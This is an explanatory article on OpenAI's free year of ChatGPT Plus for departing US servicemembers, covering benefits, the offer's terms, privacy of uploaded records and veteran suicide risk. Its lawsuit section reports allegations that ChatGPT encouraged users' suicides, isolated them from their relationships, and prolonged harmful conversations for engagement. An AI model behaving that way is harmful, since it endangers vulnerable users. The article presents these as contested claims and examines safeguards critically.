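# OpenAI's campaign to get US veterans using ChatGPT

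## Leaving the US military: benefits, job searches and existing help

OpenAI gives people who are leaving the US military a free year of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan. More than 20,000 had claimed one by November 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for veterans and servicemembers* (2026). Later that month, Graham (2026) reported in *OpenAI seeks to grow ChatGPT use among veterans* that the company wants the chatbot to become a resource for veterans dealing with benefits, new careers and the move to civilian life. A mandatory federal course, a government department and many charities already help with the same things for free, with mixed results.

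### Who leaves, and what they have to settle

Roughly 200,000 people leave active service each year by retiring or reaching the end of a term, both usually called separation. That number comes from *Military Service Teaches Important Skills, But Getting a Civilian Job After Duty* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some retire with a pension after twenty years or more, many others are in their twenties and leave after an enlistment or two, and a few leave at short notice because of an injury or a disciplinary case.

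The months around separation are hard partly because so much ends at about the same time. GAO's *Service Members Transitioning to Civilian Life* (2024) mentions housing, pay and health care. Milken Institute's *Thriving Beyond Service* (2025) describes families who must look for work and a home while still figuring out federal benefits. Most of those benefits come from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), not the department the person has just left, and most require an application.

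The paperwork usually starts with the DD214, the discharge document. It records dates of service, military job, training, decorations and the character of the discharge (honourable, for example), which affects which VA benefits the holder can get. Employers who give preference to veterans often ask for the DD214.

Health cover changes at about the same time. People who retire from the military can keep a version of Tricare, its health plan. Most others lose Tricare either immediately or after 180 days, and then have to join an employer's plan, buy cover or enrol in VA health care, which has its own eligibility rules.

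Disability compensation is a monthly, tax-free payment for an injury or illness that began or got worse during service. VA sets the amount mainly by a disability rating, a percentage representing the average loss of earning capacity from such a condition. The programme provided over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by GAO's chief scientist to a House subcommittee. The rating matters beyond the monthly payment because veterans often get one before applying for VA's other services.

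The Post-9/11 GI Bill, the main current version of the GI Bill, pays for up to 36 months of college or training and adds money for housing and books. Veteran Readiness and Employment offers counselling, retraining and job-search help to veterans whose service-connected disability makes it hard to find or keep a job. Some people qualify for both and have to work out which to use first. VA home loans normally come from private lenders, but VA guarantees part of each loan, so borrowers can usually buy without a down payment.

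Lenders and landlords still want to see an income, though, so most leavers need to find work. Pew Research Center (2019) found that one in four veterans had a civilian job lined up when they left, with the share at 46% for commissioned officers and 21% for enlisted personnel. Among veterans who served after 9/11 and had no job lined up, 57% found one in less than six months, another 21% found one within a year, 16% took longer, and 6% never found one. About four in ten post-9/11 veterans felt overqualified for their first job, and 44% had left it within a year or so. Axios' *OpenAI offers free ChatGPT Plus to help veterans* noted when the offer began that the risk of suicide is also higher in the first year after leaving.

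### The help that already exists

The main federal help is the Transition Assistance Program (TAP), which nearly everyone must go through before leaving active duty. Each servicemember fills in a self-assessment and meets a counsellor, and the programme assigns a level of support based on how ready the person seems for civilian life. Everyone takes a core curriculum. TAP also offers two-day classes on employment, higher education, vocational training and starting a business, and the services' own rules require people who need the most support to attend them.

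Participation in TAP is high, but most people start late. GAO's *Servicemembers Transitioning to Civilian Life* examined records for the year to March 2022 and found that over 90% of leavers took part. The rules generally require them to start more than a year before leaving, but 70% did not. Some of them broke no rule, since the requirement does not apply when a separation is unexpected. Most people therefore started TAP in their last twelve months of service, when OpenAI's offer is also open to them. More troubling, nearly a quarter of those who required maximum support never attended a two-day class. Three of the four special operations commands met the Pentagon's completion goal of 85% in fiscal year 2023, but only about 39% of their members began on schedule, according to GAO (2024).

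TAP is supposed to arrange a "warm handover", a personal introduction to someone at VA, the Department of Labor or another agency, for people whom counsellors consider at risk of a difficult transition. GAO found that about 41,000 servicemembers got at least one between April 2021 and March 2023, while more than 4,300 others, about one in ten of those at risk, got none. The 41,000 may include people who never reached anyone, because the Pentagon made sure that people received an agency's contact details but did not check that they had reached a person. VA and the Pentagon tested a new way of handling these introductions, but VA concluded in November 2024 that it was neither effective nor suitable for wider use. In September 2025 the Pentagon adopted a plan to compare the jobs and incomes of people who had a handover with those of people who had none.

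Opinions of TAP differ, and may depend on who is asked and whether they have had to use what it taught. The staff, officials and servicemembers whom GAO interviewed at a handful of bases were generally positive about its counselling. *The Transition Gap, Part I*, a survey of veterans and their families by the advocacy group Mission Roll Call, found that respondents often thought the programme unhelpful, and described enrolment for VA benefits as often opaque. The government has conceded that there is room for improvement. In May 2025 the secretaries of defense and veterans affairs announced a joint review of the transition programmes, as Shane (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Collins promise fixes to post-military transition programs*.

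TAP has also begun to recommend AI. In a June 2026 podcast from the Army's branch of the programme, Thomas Easterly, known as the Army's "AI Guy", suggested that soldiers enter the information from their DD214 into an AI tool, leaving out their Social Security number and other identifiers, and ask which jobs might suit them and what those jobs pay. Sisk (2026) reported this advice in *Job search ‘coaches’ gear up to help transitioning troops meet AI challenge*, alongside the efforts of human coaches.

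After separation, help is more scattered. VA answers questions by telephone, online and at its regional offices. Veterans filing a disability claim can also turn to an accredited representative, whom VA has authorised to help prepare and present claims. Many representatives work free of charge for veterans' organisations such as the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW) and Disabled American Veterans, or for county and state veterans' offices. Lawyers and claims agents can also be accredited, and may charge fees in some circumstances. Veterans looking for work can get help from nonprofits such as Hire Heroes USA, whose coaches review résumés with them and hold practice interviews.

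The federal government puts about $13 billion into programmes for veterans in transition, according to a 2024 RAND report cited in FedScoop's *OpenAI offers year of free ChatGPT to service members, veterans*, so money may not be what is missing. RAND, a research organisation, also found that few of the programmes help veterans translate their skills into civilian job requirements. A platoon sergeant may have supervised thirty people and looked after a great deal of expensive equipment, but a hiring manager who has never served will see little of that in the job title. Part of the explanation, according to a later RAND brief, is that most federal transition programmes concentrate on education and training rather than employment. In the same brief, RAND describes federal support as vast, fragmented and lacking proof of effectiveness, and says nonprofits often give more personal help.

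GAO's *Helping Service Members Transition Back to Civilian Life* describes one Pentagon programme that matches military training with civilian occupations and another that lets people complete a civilian apprenticeship while still in uniform. In February 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully assessed the effectiveness of such programmes, including the apprenticeships. In *Translating Military Skills into Careers for Veterans* (Wenger, Zaber and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers and a panel discussed how to get veterans into high-demand careers faster. When OpenAI launched its offer, Paul Nakasone, a retired general on the company's board, told reporters that the country had generally done well at helping veterans translate their skills, and gave the GI Bill as an example.

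### Two survey figures behind the offer

OpenAI has justified the offer with two statistics, without citing a source for either. The first, from its launch announcement, *Free ChatGPT for transitioning U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (2025), is that nearly half of post-9/11 veterans say adjusting to civilian life was difficult. It almost certainly comes from Pew Research Center's *The American Veteran Experience and the Post-9/11 Generation* (2019), in which 32% of post-9/11 veterans called their readjustment somewhat difficult and 16% very difficult. Pew surveyed 1,284 veterans of all eras in May and June 2019, according to Military Times (2019).

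The survey is respectable and the figure is quoted fairly, but it is seven years old and strongly reflects the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Only about one in five of the veterans who had served before September 2001 reported a difficult readjustment. Difficulty was much more common among veterans with combat experience (46%) than among those without it (18%), and the share was 66% among those who said they had suffered post-traumatic stress. Someone who leaves in 2026 after four years at a desk in Texas may not have much in common with the veterans behind the average. However, veterans of both eras were equally likely to say that the military had prepared them well for the transition, and only about half did.

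The second statistic is weaker. FedScoop reported that Katrina Mulligan, who heads national security partnerships at OpenAI's government arm, told reporters at the launch that nearly 70% of veterans say finding employment is their biggest challenge. The closest match is Prudential Financial's *Veterans cite finding a job greatest challenge when returning to civilian life*, which gives 69%. If that is the source, the figure comes from an online survey the insurer ran with Iraq and Afghanistan Veterans of America between December 2011 and January 2012, in a bad labour market. Unemployment was also unusually high in the sample. Stars and Stripes (2012) pointed out that 22% of its 1,845 post-9/11 veterans were unemployed, when the official rates for recent veterans were 13.1% in December and 9.1% in January. People without a job are more likely to name finding one as their main problem.

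Newer surveys give about half that share. In VFW's *Veterans Day News* (2023), a third of 1,000 veterans called finding a job their biggest hurdle, and Mission Roll Call got a similar result from its own poll. The surveys used different wording and samples, so the lower figures don't establish a trend, but "about a third" describes recent opinion better than "nearly 70%". Finding a job still topped the VFW list. Prudential's survey also found that 60% of respondents had trouble explaining how their military experience translates into skills that interest a civilian employer. That figure suits OpenAI's purpose better than the one Mulligan quoted, because RAND found the same gap in the federal programmes and chatbots are good at rewording a description of someone's work for a different reader.

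### What a chatbot is, and why it can be wrong

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, and it builds each reply piece by piece. Current versions can also work through a problem before they answer and look things up on the web, which makes mistakes rarer. But this training doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. VA benefits are a difficult subject for a chatbot. Thomas told Congress that claims staff have to apply numerous sections of federal law and consider the dates and places of a veteran's service, and that VA must frequently revise its policies as the law changes. A model may have learned an old rule from thousands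 of web pages and the new one from a handful, or it may merge two rules that apply to different people. A veteran who doesn't already know the rule usually can't catch the mistake. Thomas also warned, when discussing VA's own plans for AI, that even the designers of AI systems may not fully understand how they produce their output, which makes errors harder for users to detect.

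## November 2025: OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Plus for new veterans

OpenAI's offer grew out of mentoring that veterans on its staff had been doing for other people leaving the military, much of it about careers. A former Army mechanic can check a chatbot's draft résumé more easily than its answer about VA health care.

### The employees behind the offer

Vikki Lampton and Troy Peterson, both Army veterans, pushed OpenAI to make the offer, according to FedScoop. Lampton, who left the Army in 2013, leads recruiting for the company's robotics work, and Peterson is a technical program manager. Both described their experience with ChatGPT in Fox Business' *OpenAI launches free ChatGPT program for transitioning veterans entering civilian workforce*. Lampton relied on it for organising and brainstorming, and began showing the veterans she mentored how to use it. They used it to describe their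 experience in civilian terms, make sense of benefits and paperwork, and prepare for interviews. She said they picked it up quickly and felt more confident. Peterson had used it when interviewing at OpenAI, and said veterans often told him they hadn't known it could do such things.

These stories are encouraging, but they come from enthusiasts who now work for OpenAI. They also describe people who had a mentor to show them what to ask, which a free subscription does not provide. OpenAI's announcement contained no trial results and no evidence that people who used ChatGPT found work sooner.

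OpenAI briefed reporters on Friday 7 November 2025 and announced the offer publicly on Monday 10 November, the day before Veterans Day. Katrina Mulligan described what it included. Board member Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, spoke as someone who had recently retired from the Army himself. "We think that there's a better way for our veterans to transition," Axios quoted him as saying. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI offers US veterans free year of its ChatGPT Plus service*, he wanted to add technology to the military's Transition Assistance Program (TAP). The company also answered a question about users in distress, Nextgov reported.

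Nakasone made a longer case in an article for Fox News. After the Second World War, he wrote, the country passed the GI Bill instead of leaving veterans to work things out alone, and by 1947 they made up nearly half of all college students. He also mentioned VET TEC, a VA programme that helped more than 20,000 veterans train for technology jobs. He sees AI as another turning point, and thinks the most effective step now is to give veterans access to ChatGPT and similar tools. He cited research from MIT and Stanford in which AI tools raised productivity by 15%, and by more than 30% among workers newer to a field.

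The comparison with the GI Bill is exaggerated, because the GI Bill can pay for most of a degree, while a year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240 at the normal price. The productivity research is more relevant, since many veterans start again in an unfamiliar field, but it concerns people who already have a job and doesn't show that ChatGPT helps applicants get hired faster. Nakasone also wrote that nearly half of post-9/11 veterans found the transition harder than they had expected, but the Pew survey that was probably his source asked how difficult it had been.

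Nextgov reported that the offer had no affiliation with the VA or the Pentagon, so anyone who wants it has to apply to OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the company looked forward to partnering with both departments. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI announced a separate arrangement with the Pentagon that puts a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, an internal platform for the department's 3 million civilian and military personnel. Someone in their last year of service might use both, but the free year of Plus is a personal subscription, separate from the version on GenAI.mil.

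OpenAI described the free year as a small way of saying thank you. It is also a promotion, as Nakasone called it, and rivals had made similar offers. SheerID, the company that first checked applicants' eligibility, wrote in its announcement that OpenAI was "cultivating deep customer loyalty and brand advocacy" in a community with over $1.2 trillion in spending power. It added that, according to its own research, 84% of military people are more loyal to brands that give them exclusive offers. SheerID was advertising its services to other businesses, so its announcement isn't good evidence of OpenAI's motives. But the free year does turn into a paid subscription unless the user cancels, and OpenAI could want veterans as customers while also being grateful to them.

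### The subscription, the video and the 100 chats

The subscription accounts for most of the offer's value. FedScoop listed faster responses and priority access to new features as the advantages of Plus. OpenAI promised its "latest models and features" without naming a model, so subscribers should get newer ones as the company releases them. Military.com's launch report, *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT Plus Free for Veterans* (2025), named GPT-4, but that model dates from 2023 and was no longer OpenAI's latest. The free version of ChatGPT can also rewrite a résumé or explain a form, but with tighter limits and fewer features. A veteran may therefore gain little from using Plus for one cover letter but a good deal from using it over months of job applications.

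Subscribers also get an introduction to ChatGPT through OpenAI Academy, the company's training site. Its *Veterans* page lists a video in which David Sperry, another Army veteran, tells his story and works through some examples. The page also links to "100 chats for veterans", a set of opening requests written by veterans at OpenAI. Users can tap and adapt each request, often by filling in a job title or a city. The requests are divided fairly evenly between planning the move, looking for work, and settling into a job or a university.

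The planning chats are for people who are still in uniform or have just left. In some, the user asks ChatGPT for a budget for the final year of service, or a month-by-month checklist that includes medical appointments and TAP. Others compare cities by schools, rents, daycare costs and commuting times. Several are about choosing a career, including the options under SkillBridge, a Pentagon programme that places servicemembers with civilian employers before they separate. In one of the better ones, ChatGPT asks what the user enjoyed about the military and then suggests fields that offer the same things. An infantryman who liked teaching recruits might find that more useful than a list of security jobs.

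The requests for the job search itself deal with cover letters, LinkedIn profiles, mock interviews and pay. One reads, "Identify any military-specific terms in my resume and suggest civilian-friendly replacements." Another has ChatGPT play a hiring manager, wait for each answer and then criticise it. Users can hold some of these practice interviews aloud with ChatGPT's voice feature. Another request is to explain every part of a job advertisement that an average high-school senior would find hard to understand.

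The remaining third are for users who have found a job or enrolled at a university. They cover status reports, performance reviews, retirement accounts and small talk at lunch. In one, the user asks for the unwritten rules of an office, including military habits that don't fit there, and gives turning up 10 to 15 minutes early as an example. A student can ask for an email asking a professor for more time on an assignment. Much of this would be useful to anyone starting a first office job, but the writers seem to have remembered what confused them.

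Only about ten of the hundred prompts deal directly with veterans' benefits or discharge papers, although OpenAI promised straightforward explanations of both in its announcement. One begins, "Explain the key steps to obtain my DD214 and other separation documents." Others are for comparing the GI Bill with Veteran Readiness and Employment, estimating the GI Bill housing payment at three universities, finding options for health cover after separation, or qualifying for a VA home loan. These prompts deserve more care than the rest because a wrong answer could cost the user money. A user can reduce the risk by asking for the official page behind each answer and reading it.

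### Who qualifies and when to claim

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for Service Members, Veterans & Retirees* limits the offer to people who will leave active duty within the next 12 months and those who left within the past 12 months, including people who retired from the military. Veterans who left earlier do not qualify, even if they are changing careers or still dealing with a benefits problem. The terms also forbid sharing the free year with family or friends, so a veteran cannot pass it on to a spouse who is looking for work after they move.

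Each person can claim the free year once, and it starts on the day of the claim. Applicants have up to two years to claim it. Suppose a sergeant is due to leave on 1 June 2027. If she claims as soon as she can, in June 2026, the free year will end at about the time she becomes a civilian. If she waits until she leaves, it will cover her first year out. If the military postpones her separation after she claims, OpenAI won't give her a second year. Most people who want help with planning as well as the job search would probably do best to claim a few months before they leave.

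The applicant must also have a personal ChatGPT account. Applicants cannot redeem the offer with an account that belongs to an employer's Enterprise workspace, even if they switch to a personal workspace within that account. People who already pay for Plus on the web should keep their subscription, because OpenAI applies the free year to it directly. Those who pay through a phone's app store must wait until that subscription ends, then claim the offer on the web.

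Everyone else may see a checkout page before Plus starts. OpenAI tells them to check that the page shows the promotion before completing it, and to stop and contact support if it doesn't. They should also check which account they are signed in to, since OpenAI will not transfer a claimed year to another one. The company can withdraw the offer or close the account if it suspects fraud or misuse.

### Renewal and cancellation

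After the free year, the subscription renews automatically at the standard monthly price unless the user has cancelled. Users who cancel early to avoid the charge, as they safely can with many free trials, could lose the rest of the free year. OpenAI warns that Plus access "may end immediately" on cancellation and that it will not restore the promotional price. Elsewhere in the same terms, it tells people who cancelled right after signing up that their access has ended and they cannot have the offer back.

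The user has to remember to cancel a year later, perhaps in a new city and a new job, or pay $20 a month until they notice. OpenAI's terms for the veterans' offer require cancellation before the first billing date after the free period, and its general rules for promotions advise canceling at least 24 hours before renewal. Under the general rules, someone who subscribed on the web must also cancel there, through the subscription page in the account settings, because the mobile app does not allow it. A user who sets a calendar reminder for the week before renewal and cancels then would lose a few days of free access at most.

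Automatic renewal spares people who rely on ChatGPT an interruption, and the terms disclose it. But OpenAI could let people cancel early and keep the rest of their free year, as many subscription services do. That would be fairer to people whose income may have just fallen.

### From SheerID to ID.me

At launch, SheerID checked whether applicants qualified. By August 2026, OpenAI had switched to ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies and businesses. An applicant now signs in to ChatGPT and chooses to verify with ID.me on the offer page. They then sign in to ID.me or create an account, verify their military status, and allow ID.me to send the result to OpenAI. Once ChatGPT shows that they are eligible, they can claim the free year. Each ID.me identity can be linked to only one ChatGPT account at a time.

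Many veterans will already know ID.me because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses it for its own website. VA's *Privacy and security on VA.gov* describes the company as a trusted partner for checking identities online. Some applicants may therefore not need to create another account. Using ID.me could also make OpenAI's offer look more official than it is, because veterans would sign in to a commercial promotion the same way they sign in for disability payments.

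Under OpenAI's terms, ID.me may tell OpenAI whether the person is a servicemember, a veteran or a retiree, and the date their service ends or ended. If ID.me has no date, ChatGPT asks the applicant to enter it. The terms don't fully list what the companies share, so the consent screen is the best place to check. ID.me told a committee of the Montana legislature that this screen shows each item an organisation has requested, with equally large buttons for allowing and denying the request. Users can later withdraw consent to further sharing, but OpenAI will already have learned that the account belongs to someone leaving the military, and roughly when.

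ID.me itself may hold much more. When veterans verify their identity to use the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) website, the company may ask for a photo or a Social Security number, according to VA's *How to verify your identity for your ID.me account*. People who only want a discount may have to supply less. In its September 2023 *US State Privacy Notice*, which covers residents of five states, ID.me promises not to sell, rent or trade personal information. It reserves the right to send promotional emails in connection with its shopping site, though users can unsubscribe in their account preferences. It also promises not to use information from government identity checks for such marketing without consent, but that promise does not cover checks for commercial offers such as OpenAI's.

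### What happens to chats and uploaded records

Some of the example chats work only if the user hands over personal documents. In one, the user asks ChatGPT to analyse evaluation reports and training records, in another to review a credit profile, and in a third to go through the previous year's earnings and tax refund. A veteran who wants help with benefits may also be tempted to upload medical records.

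By default, OpenAI can use all of this to train its models. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that the default applies to personal workspaces on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The company does not train on data from its Business, Enterprise and Edu products unless the customer agrees. Since the veterans' offer works only on personal accounts, everyone who claims it gets the less protective default. This may surprise the many people who would assume that a paid plan is more private than a free one.

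Users can turn training off in less than a minute by opening the settings, going to "Data controls" and switching off "Improve the model for everyone". Voice conversations have a separate control. The change applies only to new conversations, so it is best made before uploading anything. For a single sensitive question, users can also open a temporary chat, which stays out of their history and does not add to ChatGPT's memory of them. OpenAI does not use these chats to improve its models as long as they remain temporary, and normally deletes them within 30 days.

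Opting out of training does not make a conversation confidential. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, treats uploaded files and images as content, just like typed messages. The company can pass personal data to firms that provide services such as hosting and customer support, and to government authorities when the law requires it. It also reserves the right to share data to prevent fraud, to protect people's safety, or when it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Such provisions are common among internet companies, but people may not think of them when they upload a photo of a medical report.

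Users can delete conversations, and OpenAI says it will then remove them from its systems within 30 days. However, it may keep data longer for legal or security reasons, such as a subpoena, and it need not remove material it has already de-identified and separated from the account if the user had allowed training. If a veteran uploads a service record and deletes the chat a month later, OpenAI may therefore still hold some of that data. The policy describes personalised advertising only for users of the Free and Go plans, which is an advantage of Plus, but those provisions would apply to a veteran who returns to the free version when the year ends.

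The law protects records uploaded to ChatGPT less than many veterans probably assume. HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of medical records, binds health-care providers, health plans and the companies that handle records for them. It generally does not cover a copy that a patient chooses to upload to a consumer chatbot. The Privacy Act limits what federal agencies, including VA and the Pentagon, can do with the records they hold, but it does not apply to OpenAI. The original records remain protected, but protection for the uploaded copy depends mostly on OpenAI's policy, general consumer law and any privacy rights the user's state provides.

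In the policy, OpenAI tells users to take special care in deciding what to share. For most of the tasks in the 100 chats, they need to share very little. ChatGPT doesn't need a name, a home address or a Social Security number to turn a list of duties into a résumé, and the Army's Thomas Easterly gave soldiers much the same advice about their DD214. Questions about benefits are harder to ask without personal details, because the answer may depend on dates of service, the character of the discharge or a diagnosis. A user can usually type in those facts without uploading the whole file. OpenAI also warns in the policy that "you should not rely on the factual accuracy of output from our models."

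## From November 2025: suicide risk and how ChatGPT responds to distress

People who use ChatGPT every day for job applications may also tell it how badly the search is going. When OpenAI briefed reporters on the free year in November 2025, Nextgov asked what the company was doing for the mental health of the people who would claim it. People who have recently left the military die by suicide more often than people still serving, and OpenAI already faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users to take their own lives. Lawyers had filed seven more the day before the briefing.

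Servicemembers, veterans and their families can reach the Veterans Crisis Line at any hour by dialling 988 and then pressing 1, or by texting 838255.

### Suicide rates after separation

Nextgov and Axios reported that the suicide rate in the first year after leaving the military is about 2.5 times the active-duty rate. Nextgov credited the figure to GAO, which used it in *Military to Civilian Transition* (2025), a review of the health exams service members have when they leave. GAO attributed the higher risk to problems such as losing a sense of purpose, strain on families and finances, and difficulty readjusting. GAO did not calculate the figure itself, and the data behind it end in 2011.

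The original study, *Time-varying associations of suicide with deployments, mental health conditions* (Shen, Cunha and Williams, 2016), used records of everyone who served in the US military between 2001 and 2011, about 3.8 million people, and counted suicides both during service and afterwards. The researchers split each person's history into quarters of a year and fitted a Cox model, a standard method for comparing how soon an event happens in different groups. The hazard rate in this model is the chance that someone alive in one quarter died by suicide in the next. In the first year after separation, this rate was 2.49 times as high as during service (95% confidence interval 2.12 to 2.91). It was still 1.63 times as high among people who had left six or more years earlier.

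Reuters Health, in a story carried by HuffPost, reported that suicide risk was 2.5 times the active-duty risk in the first three months after leaving the military and almost three times the active-duty risk between three and twelve months.

These findings don't prove that leaving the military causes suicide. Some people leave because of an injury, an illness or a disciplinary case that would have put them at risk anyway. Shen and colleagues included diagnoses, deployments and stressful events in their model, but military records miss many of the problems in a person's life. The strongest predictors in the study were current or past diagnoses of self-inflicted injury, depression, bipolar disorder, substance use and other mental health conditions. People with these diagnoses had hazard rates 1.4 to 8.3 times those of people without them.

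A later study, *Association of Suicide Risk With Transition to Civilian Life* (Ravindran, Morley and colleagues, 2020), followed nearly 1.9 million people who left the military between 2010 and 2017, for up to six years each. There were 3,030 suicides, or 43 per 100,000 people a year, nearly twice the rate expected among American adults of the same age and sex. The rate was about 62 for people who left at 20 to 24 and about 18 for those who left at 40 or older. Men had roughly three times the rate of women, and former Marines more than twice the rate of Air Force veterans. People who had served less than two years on active duty were at particular risk, with a rate of 85 between three and six months after leaving. OpenAI's offer is therefore open to people with very different levels of risk, from a retiring colonel to a 21-year-old discharged early.

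Ravindran and colleagues also found that suicide rates generally rose for six months after separation and peaked between six and twelve months. A veteran who claims the free year of Plus on leaving would have it through that peak, while someone who claims it a year earlier, to plan the move, would lose it as the risk begins to rise. That is no reason to delay, because OpenAI described its training for distress as part of ChatGPT in general, not as a feature of Plus.

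VA's annual figures cover all veterans, most of whom left the military long ago. The newest report shows 6,488 suicides in 2024, down from 6,662 in 2023, according to Kime (2026), in *Veteran suicides declined in 2024 for second straight year*. The rate barely changed, from 36.6 to 36.4 per 100,000. VA first put the 2023 total at 6,398 and raised it by 264 as more information came in, according to Slayton (2026), in *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows*. A similar revision to the 2024 total would more than erase the decline in deaths. Veterans aged 18 to 34 had the highest rates.

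U.S. Medicine, citing the VA, put the 2022 suicide rate among people who had just left the military at 41.2 per 100,000, the lowest since 2016 and nearly 20% below 2019. The active-duty rate was 23.8 in 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Calendar Year 2024 Annual Report on Suicide in the Military* (2026). The first rate is about 1.7 times the second. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the rates haven't been adjusted for age or sex, but it suggests that "2.5 times" may now overstate the gap, which is still large.

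### The lawsuits

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. In a lawsuit that Fortune (2025) reported on in August 2025, his family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, calling his death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company wrote that Raine had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating from several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

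A court will have to decide what caused the death, but much of both sides' accounts could be true. A chatbot could repeatedly recommend help and still continue a conversation that was doing harm. If that happened, OpenAI's defence is not very reassuring for veterans, because directing people to help is also central to what the company has promised them.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the seven cases on 6 November 2025. Six of the seven people they represented were adults, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI faces seven lawsuits alleging ChatGPT linked to suicides* (2025), so protections for teenagers would not have covered most of them. In its press release, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, an earlier model, without proper testing or safeguards, and blamed it for isolating people from their relationships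 and, in some cases, facilitating their deaths. TechCrunch's *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in suicides* reports that the plaintiffs also claim OpenAI rushed its safety tests to get ahead of Google's Gemini.

These are allegations, and they concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Veterans who claim the free year get newer models. The cases may eventually reveal a lot about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, but they can't show how ChatGPT answers a veteran in December 2026.

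By July 2026 the litigation had grown to about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge that there could soon be 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In mid-October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also sued OpenAI that week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, noted that the states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of their claims resembled those they had recently settled with Meta.

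On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco. The families there do not yet know whether the law can hold an AI developer responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). Swift expected that the litigation could take years. The number of cases is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT causes harm, because publicity and active law firms bring in more plaintiffs, while other families may never see the chats.

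### When ChatGPT doesn't know it is talking to a veteran

OpenAI told both Nextgov and FedScoop that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of mental or emotional distress, calm the conversation and guide the person towards real-world help. That help includes resources specific to veterans, but only "in instances where the model knows" it is talking to a servicemember or veteran. The spokesperson told Nextgov that the company had done quite a bit of testing on this, though neither outlet reported any results. FedScoop added that some research suggests generative AI is not yet fully equipped to replace therapy.

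The condition in OpenAI's answer matters because ChatGPT can't always identify veterans. It can do so if they mention their service in the conversation, or if its memory includes that fact from an earlier one. Someone who has spent a month turning Army evaluations into a résumé has probably made their service obvious. But a person who writes that they can't see the point any more may not mention the Army. If they have switched memory off, or have discussed their service only in temporary chats, ChatGPT may have no information showing that they served.

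OpenAI knows from the eligibility check that a user has served in the military. Neither statement explains whether ChatGPT receives this information. Sharing it would make veteran-specific help more reliable, but some people would object to ChatGPT taking their service into account in every conversation. OpenAI could ask users for their preference when they claim the offer.

ChatGPT will probably give general advice, such as calling 988, to a user it doesn't recognise as a veteran. That is still good advice, and callers can reach the Veterans Crisis Line by pressing 1. But the user may not know that, or that eligible veterans in a suicidal crisis can get free emergency care at any hospital. The simplest remedy would be for ChatGPT to add, whenever it gives an American the 988 number, that veterans and servicemembers should press 1. It could do this without knowing anything about the user.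 OpenAI could also put the Veterans Crisis Line number on the page where people claim the free year, so that subscribers would see it before they needed it.

Failing to recognize that a user is in distress is a bigger problem than failing to recognize that they are a veteran. Some people are direct about suicidal thoughts, but others talk about being tired, being a burden, or giving away their things. A chatbot that treats every such remark as an emergency will annoy people and perhaps lead them to say less, while one that waits for an explicit statement will respond too late for some of them. In its short answers to reporters, OpenAI did not say which remarks ChatGPT is meant to treat as an emergency.

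### A rough estimate for 20,000 subscribers

On 27 October 2025, two weeks before it announced the offer, OpenAI said in a post that it had updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise and support people in distress. TechCrunch reported that data OpenAI released around then showed more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide. According to The Express Tribune, more than 800 million people used OpenAI's services each week, so roughly one in 800 had such conversations.

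If the 20,000 people who had claimed the free year by November 2026 were typical users and all used ChatGPT every week, about 25 would talk to it about suicide in a given week. The true figure could easily be half or double that. Many people who claim a free subscription hardly use it, which would lower the number. The total over a year would be higher, because it would not be the same people every week. The estimate also relies on a year-old figure for the share of users who talk about suicide, and both the models and their users have changed since.

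Veterans in their first year out of the military may well bring up suicide more often than the average user. Many are young men, their suicide rate is well above that of other Americans of the same age and sex, and they may have lost a job, a home and a circle of friends in the same month. A survey of 2,636 veterans also found that suicidal thoughts among veterans of all ages had risen by nearly 50% in five years, while attempts stayed stable (Kime, 2026, *Suicidal ideations rise among veterans, but attempts remain stable, study finds*). But people who apply for a subscription and plan a job search may be coping better than those who don't, and some may use ChatGPT only for work.

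At 41.2 suicides per 100,000, about eight of 20,000 recent leavers would die by suicide in a year, and at the active-duty rate about five would. Subscribers include people who have left the military and people who are about to, so the expected number is probably between the two even if ChatGPT had no effect. A death among subscribers would therefore not by itself show that the chatbot was to blame. OpenAI also could not show that ChatGPT had saved lives by pointing to a year with four deaths instead of seven, because chance could produce that difference. Independent reviews of what ChatGPT told people in distress would be far more informative, provided they protected users' privacy.

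### How VA uses AI for suicide prevention

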